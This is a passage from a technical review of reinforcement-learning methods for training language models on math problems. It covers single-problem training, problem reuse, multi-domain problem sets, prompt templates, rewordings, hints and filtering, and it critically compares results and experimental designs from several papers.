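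Much of the gain came from better-formed answers. Wang and colleagues repeated the run with a reward for any response that contained an extractable final answer, whether right or wrong, and the average rose to 29.2%, about two-thirds of the gain from the correctness reward. On the set of 1,209 problems, the same format reward reached 28.7%. The untrained model had room to improve its formatting, since about 40% of its MATH500 responses ended in repeated text. With the 7-billion-parameter version, placing the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt raised the average from 22.4% to 37.4% without any training, compared with 40.2% after training on the problem.

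Still, the problem's content made some difference. When they cut the sail problem down to "calculate the cube root of 2,048", the average reached only 30.0%, barely above the average with the format reward. They suggest that the full problem leaves room for different lines of reasoning, while the short one requires only a calculation.

Test accuracy also kept rising after the model had mastered its one training problem. Success on the geometry problem was close to 100% before step 100, but average test accuracy rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Groups with only right answers have no effect on the update, but at a success rate of 99.9%, about one of the 128 groups in each step's 1,024 rollouts still contains a wrong answer, which gets a large negative advantage. Wang and colleagues conjecture that as the policy explores new ways of writing solutions, these rare penalties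 discourage those that make it fail a problem it can already solve.

That exploration was partly due to an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards uncertainty over the next token. Without the bonus, training on the sail problem improved test accuracy little after step 150. With it, entropy and response length rose after about 1,300 steps. By step 1,860, the policy's responses to the sail problem contained a correct calculation surrounded by multilingual nonsense, although its answers to test problems remained readable and 74% of its MATH500 answers were correct. These runs cannot show that a tiny set preserves entropy, because once the policy solves the problem nearly every time, few groups lower entropy further, while the bonus acts at every step. The subset runs of Jin and colleagues had no entropy bonus.

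How far one problem can replace many depends on the starting model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the sail problem as the single problem and the 16 highest-ranked problems as the small set:

| Starting model | Before training | 1 problem | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
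| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | – | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 47.9 | 49.1 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem produced 95% of the gain from training on 1,209. For the model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, one problem produced only 59% of the gain, and accuracy began to fall after about 100 steps. That model kept improving for longer when trained on 4 or 16 problems. A model that already answers in a usable form has less to gain from a single problem, so results from Qwen2.5-Math probably understate the value of a larger set.

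A single problem can also contain variety. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several disciplines worked better than any single natural one. This suggests measuring a problem set by the number of skills it exercises as well as the number of problems it contains.

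### How often a problem can return

For sets of between one and 17,000 problems, the practical question is how often the problems can be repeated without hurting training. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, held the total number of problem presentations constant and varied how often each problem recurred. With a budget of 50,000 presentations, for instance, a reuse factor of 25 would mean 2,000 problems and a factor of 100 would mean 500. They sampled each subset separately, kept the mix of difficulties the same, and ordered the problems from easy to hard on every pass.

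They define test loss as the share of 500 held-out problems answered wrongly. It did not get significantly worse up to a reuse factor of 25, but there were clear signs of overfitting at 100. They conclude that the total amount of training matters more than the number of distinct problems. The pattern resembles the entropy column of Jin and colleagues, where set size makes little difference over a wide range and then the results change sharply.

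But this safe range of up to 25 passes applies to accuracy on a single attempt. Chen and colleagues made only 20 passes over the MATH training problems, yet this lowered Pass@256 while Pass@1 held steady. A team that tracked only test loss would have missed the harm. Until someone measures Pass@k across reuse factors, it is safer not to assume that 25 passes will also preserve alternative solutions.

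A chemistry experiment shows that repeating the same training examples can do harm that appears only after later training. *Solvent* (2026) trained models to plan a chemical synthesis backwards from the target molecule. The researchers first trained a model to imitate a fixed collection of worked solutions for one, two or three passes, then applied the same reinforcement learning to the one-pass and three-pass versions. Before reinforcement learning, more passes raised Pass@1 from 26.4% to 32.9% and even Pass@8 from 69.6% to 75.3%. Afterwards, the one-pass version scored 53.4% and the three-pass version 47.4%. The researchers attribute this to the one-pass model being more able to explore.

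Imitation repeats the same solution texts, however, whereas RLVR samples new solutions each time a problem returns. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) uses a design that separates the two kinds of repetition. It trains three copies of a model on the model's own correct solutions, always for 140 updates of 32 examples:

| Training set | Distinct problems | Visits per problem | Times each solution text recurs |
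|---|---|---|---|
| One solution per problem, repeated | 579 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| One solution per problem, used once | 4,480 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A new solution at each visit | 579 | 7.7 | 1.0 |

The paper attributes fragility under later training to repeated solutions. This result comes from supervised training, so it applies to RLVR only by analogy. Early in an RLVR run, the policy produces new solutions when a problem repeats, as in the third row. Once the policy has narrowed, its rollouts are nearly copies of earlier ones, and training resembles the first row. The number of times a problem set can be reused without harm would then depend on how much variety the policy still has, so a fixed limit such as 25 would not suit every run.

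### Several domains in one set

Mathematics problems, however many, exercise only some of a model's abilities. In the runs of Jin and colleagues, Pass@64 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, fell from 80.5% to 72.9% after training on the full mathematics set, and to 67.8% after training on the clustered 616 problems instead. Average accuracy there rose in both cases, so the policy became more reliable on some instructions but came to fail others in all 64 attempts. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely changed accuracy in code and science and made some larger models worse at logic puzzles.

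An obvious response is to add other domains, because a habit that is rewarded in mathematics is less likely to be rewarded everywhere if the set also contains code and puzzles. However, a problem's topic is only a rough guide to what a model learns from it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on number theory reached 66.1% after training on one number theory problem and 82.3% after training on one precalculus problem. The comparison is loose, because the first run did best at step 20 and the second at step 1,040.

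*Scaling Up RL*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes training on a much broader mix of about 136,000 problems:

| Domain | Problems | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | right or wrong |
| Logic puzzles, from 96 kinds of task | 37,000 | partial credit |
| Science and engineering | 25,000 | right or wrong |
| Code | 24,000 | share of tests passed |
| Instruction following | 10,000 | partial credit |

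Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and took about 16,000 GPU hours. Average Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The model trained on problems from all five domains, so these gains do not show that training in one domain improved performance in another.

A mix like this can change the type of reward and the number of correct solutions as well as the subject matter. A reward for the share of tests passed gives programs that nearly work a higher score than those that do not, even when all eight programs in a group fail at least one test. Some of the puzzles, such as Rubik's Cube, also have many correct solutions. Either feature could make the learning signal last longer, regardless of the number of domains.

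The recipe also included several direct defences against collapse: Clip-Higher with an upper bound of 1.4, a high sampling temperature, a filter that removed problems whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, and a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy. The NVIDIA team found that a higher temperature only delayed the loss of entropy and that the KL penalty was a stronger and more stable remedy. But the penalty can come to dominate the updates as the policy moves away from the reference copy, so the team periodically replaced the reference with a recent version of the policy and restarted the optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into parameter changes.

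The order of the runs helps separate the effect of these resets from that of the problem mix. The first run covered four domains, without instruction following, but this variety did not prevent it from ending with unstable training and falling validation scores. Validation scores improved again after the team reset the reference and the optimiser and continued with the same problems and settings. The team added the instruction-following problems only in the third run, which continued until the model began to repeat its answers without stopping.

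Wang and colleagues started from the same distilled model, and their training on one problem began to fail after about 100 steps even with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. A broad problem set may well have helped NVIDIA's run last so much longer, but the two recipes also differ in clipping, filtering, temperature and resets. Running NVIDIA's recipe for the same number of steps, once on 40,000 mathematics problems and once on 40,000 problems from all five domains, would show how much the mix of domains contributes.

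## Rewording problems and varying instructions

Large problem sets are expensive to build because every new problem needs a reliable answer. Changing the prompt while keeping the problem and its answer is cheaper, because the same program can still check the responses. But a reworded problem may call for the same solution as before, so rewording can counter narrowing only if it leads the policy to solve the problem differently, or to solve one that it used to fail.

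### One problem under many instructions

A training prompt consists of a problem and a template, the fixed text around the problem that includes instructions on how to respond. Most RLVR runs use a single template. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mixes many in one run. Some call for free-form working or step-by-step reasoning, and others for the reasoning and answer in separate tags or a solution followed by a tagged check. The paper uses 13 templates to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, and 35, most of them written by a language model, to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The larger set leaves out the templates that call for a check, because they slightly lowered accuracy in a model whose responses already often expressed self-doubt.

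Each time a problem comes up, the program picks a template at random and uses it for all eight rollouts, so GRPO compares only responses to the same instructions. The reward combines the usual 0 or 1 for the answer with a format score between 0 and 1. A typical tagged template gives a quarter of a point for each required tag that appears exactly once. If a template has no required format, every response gets a format score of 1, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The method needs no extra rollouts, and the templates work for any problem.

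All runs used the same 8,523 problems from MATH. The table gives the percentage of all benchmark questions answered correctly at each run's best checkpoint:

| Starting model | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

Lu and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by their benchmark scores, which favours longer runs because they offer more checkpoints to choose from. The comparison also depends on how the scores are averaged. When each benchmark counted equally, the checkpoint that scored 51.8 tied with DAPO at 44.1. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the scores cannot show whether it could solve a wider range of problems over many attempts.

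The clearer benefit is longer training. The baselines collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while PrAg-PO ran past 2,000, although it too may collapse eventually. Accuracy often broke down amid sharp upward spikes in entropy, so this differs from the entropy collapse described so far. PrAg-PO's entropy was smoother than DAPO's and began to fluctuate later, but it was not consistently higher. A much stronger KL penalty also delayed the breakdown in GRPO, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

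Lu and colleagues suggest that training is stable because the update for each template has two parts, one that improves reasoning under any instructions and one that suits only that template. When a batch mixes templates, the shared parts would add up and the template-specific parts would partly cancel. They did not measure the two parts.

Mixing templates also reduces exact repetition. If one step is one batch of 128 problems, 2,480 steps amount to about 37 passes over the set, but with 13 templates, each pairing of problem and template appeared only about three times. With 35 templates and 1,160 steps, each pairing appeared less than once on average.

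Varying the prompts was not enough by itself, though. With the templates but no format rewards, the model ignored the instructions and wrote free-form solutions to everything. Accuracy was lower throughout, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps. The responses apparently have to vary too. Even with format rewards, much of that variety may be in the layout. In one published example, the trained model answered a question about complex numbers under three templates. All three solutions used the same property of the cube roots of unity and differed mainly in notation and in which steps they spelled out.

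The trained model scored about equally well under each template, which Lu and colleagues take as evidence that no single "gold" prompt produced the gain. But the model could have learned most from one template and then applied the skill under all of them. Separate training runs, each with one template and its format reward, would settle this.

### Four wordings and one pool of answers

In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4-Turbo to write three rephrasings of each of the 7,498 training problems in MATH, changing the wording, format or order of information but not the answer. In one example, the model must find how much Tim needs to invest at 7% a year, compounded quarterly, to have $60,000 after five years. With the original wording, the model used the standard interest formula. When the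 question described a deposit growing by 1.75% a quarter for 20 quarters, it worked out a discount factor, and with a third wording it used the effective annual rate. All three methods give about $42,409. The second wording also makes the problem slightly easier, because it gives the quarterly rate and the number of quarters, which the model would otherwise have to calculate.

The method, TA-GRPO, samples eight rollouts for each of the four wordings and pools all 32 into one group, so each advantage depends on the mean and standard deviation of all 32 rewards. Suppose the policy gets 0 of 8 right with the original wording and 1, 3 and 0 of 8 right with the other three. Ordinary GRPO would give no learning signal from the original wording. In the pool, the four correct rollouts each have an advantage of +2.65 and the 28 wrong ones −0.38. Pooling can also create a signal when all eight rollouts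 for each wording get the same reward. If the original wording always fails and the other three always succeed, correct rollouts get +0.58 and wrong ones −1.73.

The update then treats every response as an answer to the original question. A solution that the policy found through an easier wording therefore becomes more likely under the original one. To correct for the switch, TA-GRPO uses the ratio of a response's probability under the original wording to its probability under the wording that produced it. Le and colleagues prove that this ratio averages 1 and that its variance is at most

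e^σ − 1

where σ is a bound on how much the policy's responses differ between wordings. At σ = 1 the bound is 1.7, and at σ = 3 it is 19. This exposes a tension in the method. A rewording adds variety only if it changes the responses, but the more it changes them, the noisier the correction can become. The proof also covers the unclipped ratio for a whole response, while training clips a separate ratio for each token, so the actual updates need not be unbiased.

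The runs made two passes over MATH. Average Pass@32 on four competition benchmarks, in per cent, was:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | TA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 46.1 | 53.5 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 57.5 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25.9 | 27.3 | 27.9 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.8 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 48.4 |

Ordinary GRPO also raised Pass@32 in these short runs, so they do not test whether rewording prevents the losses that appear after many passes.

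TA-GRPO also used four times as many rollouts as the baselines in the table. When the baselines also got 32 rollouts per problem, its lead on AIME 2024 shrank from 7.0 to 3.5 points with the smaller Qwen model and from 10.0 to 6.9 with the larger one. On AIME 2025, it led by only 1.4 and 2.1 points, less than one problem out of 30. Extra sampling therefore explains a good part of the original gap, though some advantage remains. The additional rollouts raised training time for the smaller model from about 6 hours to 24 on two A100 GPUs.

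Rephrasing alone produced about half of the gain. Without pooling or the switch to the original wording, it improved average Pass@32 on six benchmarks by 2.6 and 2.2 points for the two Qwen models, compared with 5.0 and 4.4 points for the full method.

The evidence that rewording makes the policy explore more is weaker than the evidence from the scores. In the untrained Qwen models, the share of problems whose responses all received the same reward was 18.6 and 13.8 percentage points lower in the pooled groups than in the original groups of eight. But responses in a larger group are less likely to all receive the same reward, even without rewording. At a success rate of 5%, 66% of groups of eight are entirely wrong, compared with 19% of groups of 32. Le and colleagues also compared numerical representations of the responses' text and found greater differences within the pools. Responses to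 different wordings could score as more diverse on that measure just because they repeat different words from the question.

Rewording problems may reduce the need to collect new ones, since GRPO and DAPO needed up to 2.5 times as many problems to match TA-GRPO's Pass@32. But training on those extra problems takes less computation than training on reworded versions. With eight rollouts per problem or wording and the same number of passes, 2.5 problems need 20 rollouts per pass, while one problem in four wordings needs 32. Where suitable problems already exist, adding them seems more efficient than rewording.

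### Harder versions with the same answer

*Harder Is Better* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the new versions harder as well as different. Its method, multi-aspect question reformulation, uses OpenAI's o3 to rewrite each MATH problem in three ways while keeping its answer. In one original problem, Berengere and Emily are buying a 6-euro cake in Paris. Emily has a five-dollar bill, a euro is worth $1.25, and the solver must find how many euros Berengere has to add, which is 2.

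One version adds a long story about a famous pastry shop and the two women's research. Another defines the "euro-gap" of a purchase and asks for its value. The third gives the exchange rate as the ratio of two positive integers that sum to 9 and whose squares sum to 41. The integers are 5 and 4, so the rate is 1.25.

Each version enters the training set as a problem of its own, with its own group of eight rollouts, so GRPO never compares rewards between versions. Writing all 22,500 cost about $184. The enlarged set has four times as many problems as the original, so a fair comparison must give the original set more passes. Dai and colleagues did this with four models, using a version of GRPO that gives more weight to hard problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

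| Model | Original problems, standard run | Original problems, more passes | Original and reformulated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.8 | 39.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.7 | 32.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 16.5 | 16.6 | 17.8 |

The runs in the last two columns used the same amount of training data. For three of the four models, extra passes over the original problems added about 0.1 points or less. Replacing those passes with reformulated problems added 1.1 to 2.3 points for all four. This is good evidence that new versions of a problem can help more than further repetition, at least for Pass@1.

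It is less certain how much of the benefit comes from difficulty. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, simple rephrasings from the earlier MetaMath collection raised the average from 39.9% to 40.7%. The story, new-term and sub-problem versions reached 41.0%, 41.2% and 41.5% when used separately, and 42.2% together. But o3 wrote these harder versions, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the MetaMath rephrasings. When the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the harder versions instead, they reached 41.1%, only 0.4 points above the simple rephrasings, so the quality of the model writing the problems may matter as much as their difficulty.

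### Help with problems the policy fails

Making a problem harder does not help if every rollout is already wrong. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) made such problems easier by adding part of a worked solution to the prompt. They first examined how difficulty affects training without hints, using two sets drawn from 220,000 mathematics problems. Nemotron-1.5B solved each of the roughly 4,000 easy problems in seven or eight of eight attempts, and each of the 4,000 hard ones at most once. Pass@k at large k fell below the starting model's after 1,000 steps of GRPO on the easy problems. It rose with training on the hard problems, but slowly, because few rollouts earned a reward.

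A hint speeds this up by making a group of rollouts more likely to contain a right answer. Suppose a solution has two halves, and the policy gets each half right 10% of the time. It then solves the whole problem 1% of the time, so only 15% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a right answer. If the prompt supplies the first half, 81% do. Li and colleagues show that, for an idealised policy, a suitable hint can reduce the number of samples needed from about 1/p to roughly 1/√p, where p is the chance of success without help. In this example, that means about 10 samples instead of 100.

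In the main run, they selected about 26,000 of the hardest problems, added the first half of each worked solution as a hint, and kept the problems that the model still solved in no more than four of eight attempts. After 100 steps, they shortened the hints to a quarter of the solution and trained for another 1,900 steps. All rollouts in a group had the same hint, and the updates raised or lowered the rollouts' probability under the hinted prompt. The policy was therefore trained to finish partial solutions, and any improvement on problems without hints had to carry over from that training.

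The gains carried over to tests without hints, where average Pass@1 on five benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. Training with half-solution hints throughout gave 60.3%, and a final stage without hints brought no further gain. With 32 attempts per problem, the starting model failed 5 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and 6 on AIME 2025. The trained model failed 2 and 3, all of which the starting model had also failed. Yue and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen2.5-7B, where training only removed problems from the solved set.

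These gains are measured from the starting model, so they reflect both the hints and a long reinforcement learning run. Accuracy on hard problems did rise faster during training with hints than without them. But the method needs worked solutions, which RLVR normally doesn't require, and here they came from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

*P²O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces worked solutions with instructions that a program improves by trial and error. After each pass, P²O collects the problems with at most one correct answer in six rollouts. A language model reads some of the failed attempts and proposes better instructions, and the search procedure GEPA keeps those that also help on other hard problems. On the next pass, P²O samples six rollouts per hard problem using a selection of these instructions, and GRPO compares all six as one group. The update treats the responses as answers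 to the problem without the instructions, much as in TA-GRPO, and skips tokens whose probability changes too much when the instructions are removed.

These templates can contain mathematical help as well as instructions. In one hard problem, the model had to find the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1. Without a template, it placed three spheres on a plane with the fourth on top and answered 1 + √2, or about 2.41. With a template that suggested placing objects at the corners of regular polyhedra and supplied a constant for the regular tetrahedron, it reached the right answer, 1 + √6/2, or about 2.22. Such a template is close to a hint, even though it serves many problems.

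With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on six benchmarks was, in per cent:

| Training set | GRPO, 6 rollouts | GRPO, 8 rollouts | DAPO | P²O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 DeepMath problems | 54.8 | 54.9 | 51.6 | 63.0 |
| 5,000 DeepScaler problems | 60.5 | 56.4 | 58.8 | 64.7 |

P²O's search for templates uses as much compute as two rollouts per problem, so the matching baseline is GRPO with eight rollouts. On DeepScaler, that baseline scored 4.1 points below GRPO with six rollouts, although more rollouts should not lower the score. If single runs vary that much, P²O's 4.2-point lead over the six-rollout run is weak evidence. Its lead of about eight points on DeepMath is more convincing.

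The prompt used for the update mattered a great deal. In a version of P²O without the token filter, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, below plain GRPO, when Lu, Zhang and colleagues updated the policy under the template instead of the bare problem. The policy had probably come to rely on the templates. QuestA updated the policy under the hinted prompt, and the policy still improved without hints. One possible reason is that each hint belonged to a single problem, so the policy had no common set of instructions to depend on.

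More effective templates did not always lead to a better trained model. On DeepMath, again without the token filter, templates written with the help of the stronger model Kimi-K2 had an average solve rate of 24.4% on held-out hard problems, compared with 16.2% for templates written by the starting model. But training with the Kimi-K2 templates gave a final accuracy of 57.9%, compared with 64.2% for the starting model's own templates. Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy absorbs solutions more easily when they are close to its own way of reasoning.

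### A learning signal without lasting variety

Lu, Zhang and colleagues stopped training after the first pass over DeepMath and sampled answers to the 1,980 hard problems again, with and without templates. Without a template, all six rollouts were wrong for 559 of the problems, which left GRPO no learning signal. Adding a template produced at least one right answer for 202 of those 559, so GRPO could learn from them again.

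Not all 202 can be credited to the templates, however, because a problem that fails six times may succeed on the next six by chance. The researchers had no second sample without templates to measure how often that happens. The effect may be large. All 1,980 problems had qualified as hard by succeeding at most once in six rollouts during the pass, yet their success rate in the new sample without templates was 47.7%, partly because of training in the meantime and partly because of luck. The fairer estimate of the templates' effect is the smaller improvement over the whole group, from 47.7% to 53.0%, because the researchers selected that group before drawing either sample.

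Even a genuine learning signal may not preserve entropy. Suppose the policy gives a right answer 2% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. The entropy over these two outcomes is 0.10 nats. If a hint helps training raise the right answer's probability to 50%, entropy rises to 0.69. If training continues until that probability reaches 98%, entropy falls back to 0.10, so the policy has learned to solve the problem but is as narrow as before. A hint determines whether GRPO can learn from a group at all, but the later change in entropy depends on how far training raises the probability of the successful answer.

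QuestA's runs are consistent with this. When Li and colleagues kept the half-solution hints throughout, entropy began to fall after about 100 steps, so in another run they switched to shorter hints at that point, and entropy rose over the course of training. Shorter hints make the problems harder again, and Cui and colleagues had found that updates on harder problems reduce entropy less. Some of the rise could also come from measuring entropy on a new kind of prompt after the switch. The increase in the number of AIME problems solved within 32 attempts is therefore better evidence than the entropy curve that the model's range widened.

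Format rewards can also produce an update from a group of responses that are all wrong. If eight wrong responses under one of PrAg-PO's tagged templates differ in their tags, their rewards differ, and GRPO reinforces the higher-scoring ones. But this update trains the policy to use the tags and does not help it find the answer.

### Rewordings that change the answer

A general instruction to show one's working leaves the problem intact, but a rewording can change the correct answer without anyone noticing, which makes the stored answer wrong for the new version. Dai and colleagues used o3 to compare 100 reformulated problems of each kind with their originals. It rated 99 of the story versions equivalent, and 97 each of the new-term and sub-problem versions. At those rates, about 525 of the 22,500 new problems would have a wrong stored answer. The samples are small, though, and three failures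 in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. o3 also generated the default set of reformulations, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

Such errors can make problems look harder than they are. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 79.8% of the original problems, 77.3% of the story versions, 76.9% of the new-term versions and 72.0% of the sub-problem versions. If rewording changed the correct answer in 3% of the new-term versions, that alone would lower measured accuracy by about 2.4 points, which is most of the 2.9-point drop. Only the sub-problem versions are clearly harder.

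Dai and colleagues argue that these errors do little harm in training. If the answer has changed, the policy is very unlikely to reach the stored one by accident. All eight rollouts then count as wrong, every advantage is zero, and the only harm is wasted sampling. This is reasonable when each version has its own group, but it can fail if the policy overlooks the change or recognises the original problem. Suppose 2% of its responses give the stored answer for either reason. About 15% of groups of eight would contain at least one such response. A lone match gets an advantage of +2.65, so the update rewards the policy for answering the original problem instead of the reworded one.

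The argument does not apply to TA-GRPO, which assumes that all four wordings are equivalent and pools their rewards. Suppose the policy has mastered the original and two rewordings, but the third rewording has a different answer. The 24 responses to the sound versions are right, and the other eight count as wrong even if they correctly solve the question they were given. The problem would have dropped out of training without the faulty version. Instead, the 24 right responses each get an advantage of +0.58, and training keeps strengthening solutions that the policy already prefers.

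## Replacing problems during training

A reworded problem set is still fixed, and the model becomes familiar with the new wordings too. Some runs therefore replace problems during training, which requires deciding when to change the set, which problems to remove and which to add.

### One swap at step 300

Liang and colleagues tested replacing problems during training in a small experiment that led them to SvS. They trained the same policy in two separate runs. One run used MATH-12k, a set of about 12,000 competition problems, throughout. The other started with those problems plus 36,000 rephrasings from MetaMath, and at step 300 they replaced the rephrasings with similar ones.

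Entropy fell more slowly in the second run and began to rise after the swap. Pass@32 was also higher, particularly near the swap. Liang and colleagues interpreted the rise as a sign that the policy was again exploring new ways of reasoning.

Entropy also declined more slowly on the test problems, which stayed the same, so the slower decline was not just an effect of measuring entropy on unfamiliar problems. Liang and colleagues do not report the later rise in entropy separately for training and test problems, so the gain in Pass@32 is better evidence that replacing training problems changed the policy.

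The swap came surprisingly early. If this experiment used 256 problems per step, like the paper's main runs, the first policy had made 6.4 passes over its problems by step 300 and the second only 1.6. Tan and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy up to 25 passes, so repetition had probably not yet made the discarded rephrasings less useful.

The design also can't separate the effect of renewing the problem set from that of enlarging it, because the second run did both and no run kept the first 36,000 rephrasings after step 300. An outside model wrote the rephrasings, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some may no longer match their stored answers. Only one run swapped its problems, and only once, so the experiment can't establish the best interval between swaps. A better test would use the same rephrasings in several runs, introducing them all at once in one run and in instalments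 of different lengths in the others.

### Skipping problems without a signal

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, a simpler kind of renewal that changes only which problems count in each update. The program drops from the batch every problem whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, then samples more problems until the batch is full of problems with both right and wrong rollouts. The dropped problems stay in the training set and are tried again on the next pass.

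*DAPO* added dynamic sampling last, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any component. Some of that gain may depend on the order, since *DAPO* measured each component on top of the earlier ones. Total training time hardly changed, because the policy needed fewer steps and the time per step depended mostly on the longest responses.

The program has to sample more groups as the policy improves. If every problem had a success rate of 90%, it would need about 1.8 groups of eight answers to get one mixed group, meaning one with both correct and incorrect answers. At 99%, it would need about 13. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school mathematics, found that each batch required up to 3 to 9 times more samples. The model's developers saved surplus mixed groups for the next batch.

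*POLARIS*, an open recipe published by An, Xie and colleagues in 2025, avoids the extra sampling by filling the gaps with copies of mixed groups from the same batch. If 40% of the groups are mixed, each counts two and a half times on average. Every group in the batch then provides a learning signal, but the batch covers fewer problems.

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which training went better without dynamic sampling. The paper suggests that the filter can remove a problem's correct responses and leave only inferior ones. This explanation does not fit *DAPO*'s rule, which keeps or discards all the responses in a group together.

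Two other criticisms concern hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size limits training to a narrow range of medium-difficulty problems. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts contains both right and wrong responses only 28% of the time. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on such problems the filter greatly increases the average penalty for a wrong response but barely changes the average reward for a right one.

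Both effects are real, but the filter is not clearly to blame for either. All-wrong groups have zero advantages and so have no effect in ordinary GRPO, which means the groups that do are already mostly of medium difficulty. The average penalty rises only because the filter removes those zeros from the average. The advantages within each remaining group are unchanged and still sum to zero. *Reinforce-Ada* addresses the underlying shortage of right answers by giving hard problems more rollouts.

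### Removing mastered problems

*POLARIS* goes further and removes problems permanently. An and colleagues update each problem's success rate during training and, at the end of each stage, drop every problem above 90%, which with eight rollouts means every problem the model answered correctly all eight times. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes starting each stage by discarding the problems that the policy fully solved in the previous one.

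The clearest evidence for such filtering comes from removing problems before training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved about 14,000 of the 40,000 problems in the DeepScaleR set in all eight attempts. An and colleagues found that training on the other 26,000 gave consistently better results than training on the full set. Removing every problem solved in more than half the attempts, which left 19,000, hurt training. They attribute this to an excess of hard problems, but the smaller set was also less varied, and its problems were repeated more often for the same amount of training.

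Removing mastered problems between stages was not enough to keep rollouts varied. An et al. saw rollouts share more of their phrases as training continued, so they raised the sampling temperature at each stage, from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model. He et al. added an entropy bonus that grows whenever entropy drops below a target. Neither recipe isolates the effect of removing problems.

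Chen and colleagues did isolate the effect of skipping easy problems, and they measured Pass@256. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with a rule that gives right answers less weight than wrong ones. Unlike GRPO, this rule also updates on groups that are entirely right, so skipping those groups makes a difference. All scores are in per cent:

| Training | Pass@1, OlympiadBench | Pass@256, OlympiadBench | Pass@1, Minerva | Pass@256, Minerva |
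|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| All problems, 20 passes | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| All problems, stopped after 5 passes | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Skipping problems with 8 of 8 right | 36.5 | 77.6 | 32.6 | 80.2 |
| Skipping problems with 6 or more right | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Skipping easy problems recovered most of the lost Pass@256 but lowered Pass@1. Stopping training early did nearly as well on OlympiadBench without selecting any problems.

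Bayesian Boundary Gating, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, weights a problem by how much a small rise in its success rate would improve Pass@k. For a known success rate p, that value is

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

Since p is unknown, the method averages over the values of p compatible with the observed rollouts. With k set to 16, the weights for problems with zero, one, two and three correct rollouts out of eight are about 6.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the method skips problems with four or more. It matched or slightly exceeded the base model's Pass@256 on both benchmarks.

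These skips are temporary, because the policy attempts every problem again on the next pass. Permanently removing a problem based on so few rollouts is riskier, because a policy that solves a problem 80% of the time will still get it right eight times in a row 17% of the time. Kong, Guo and colleagues criticise methods that schedule problems by difficulty for relying on unstable and biased estimates.

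Difficulty may also be the wrong thing to filter by. In *POLARIS V2*, An, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that stopped improving after about 300 steps. Filtering out easy problems brought no obvious gain, nor did raising the temperature or adding an entropy bonus. They then sorted the problems by how many intermediate results the right and wrong solutions shared. Entropy collapsed when they trained on problems with little overlap, but fell only gradually when they trained on the rest.

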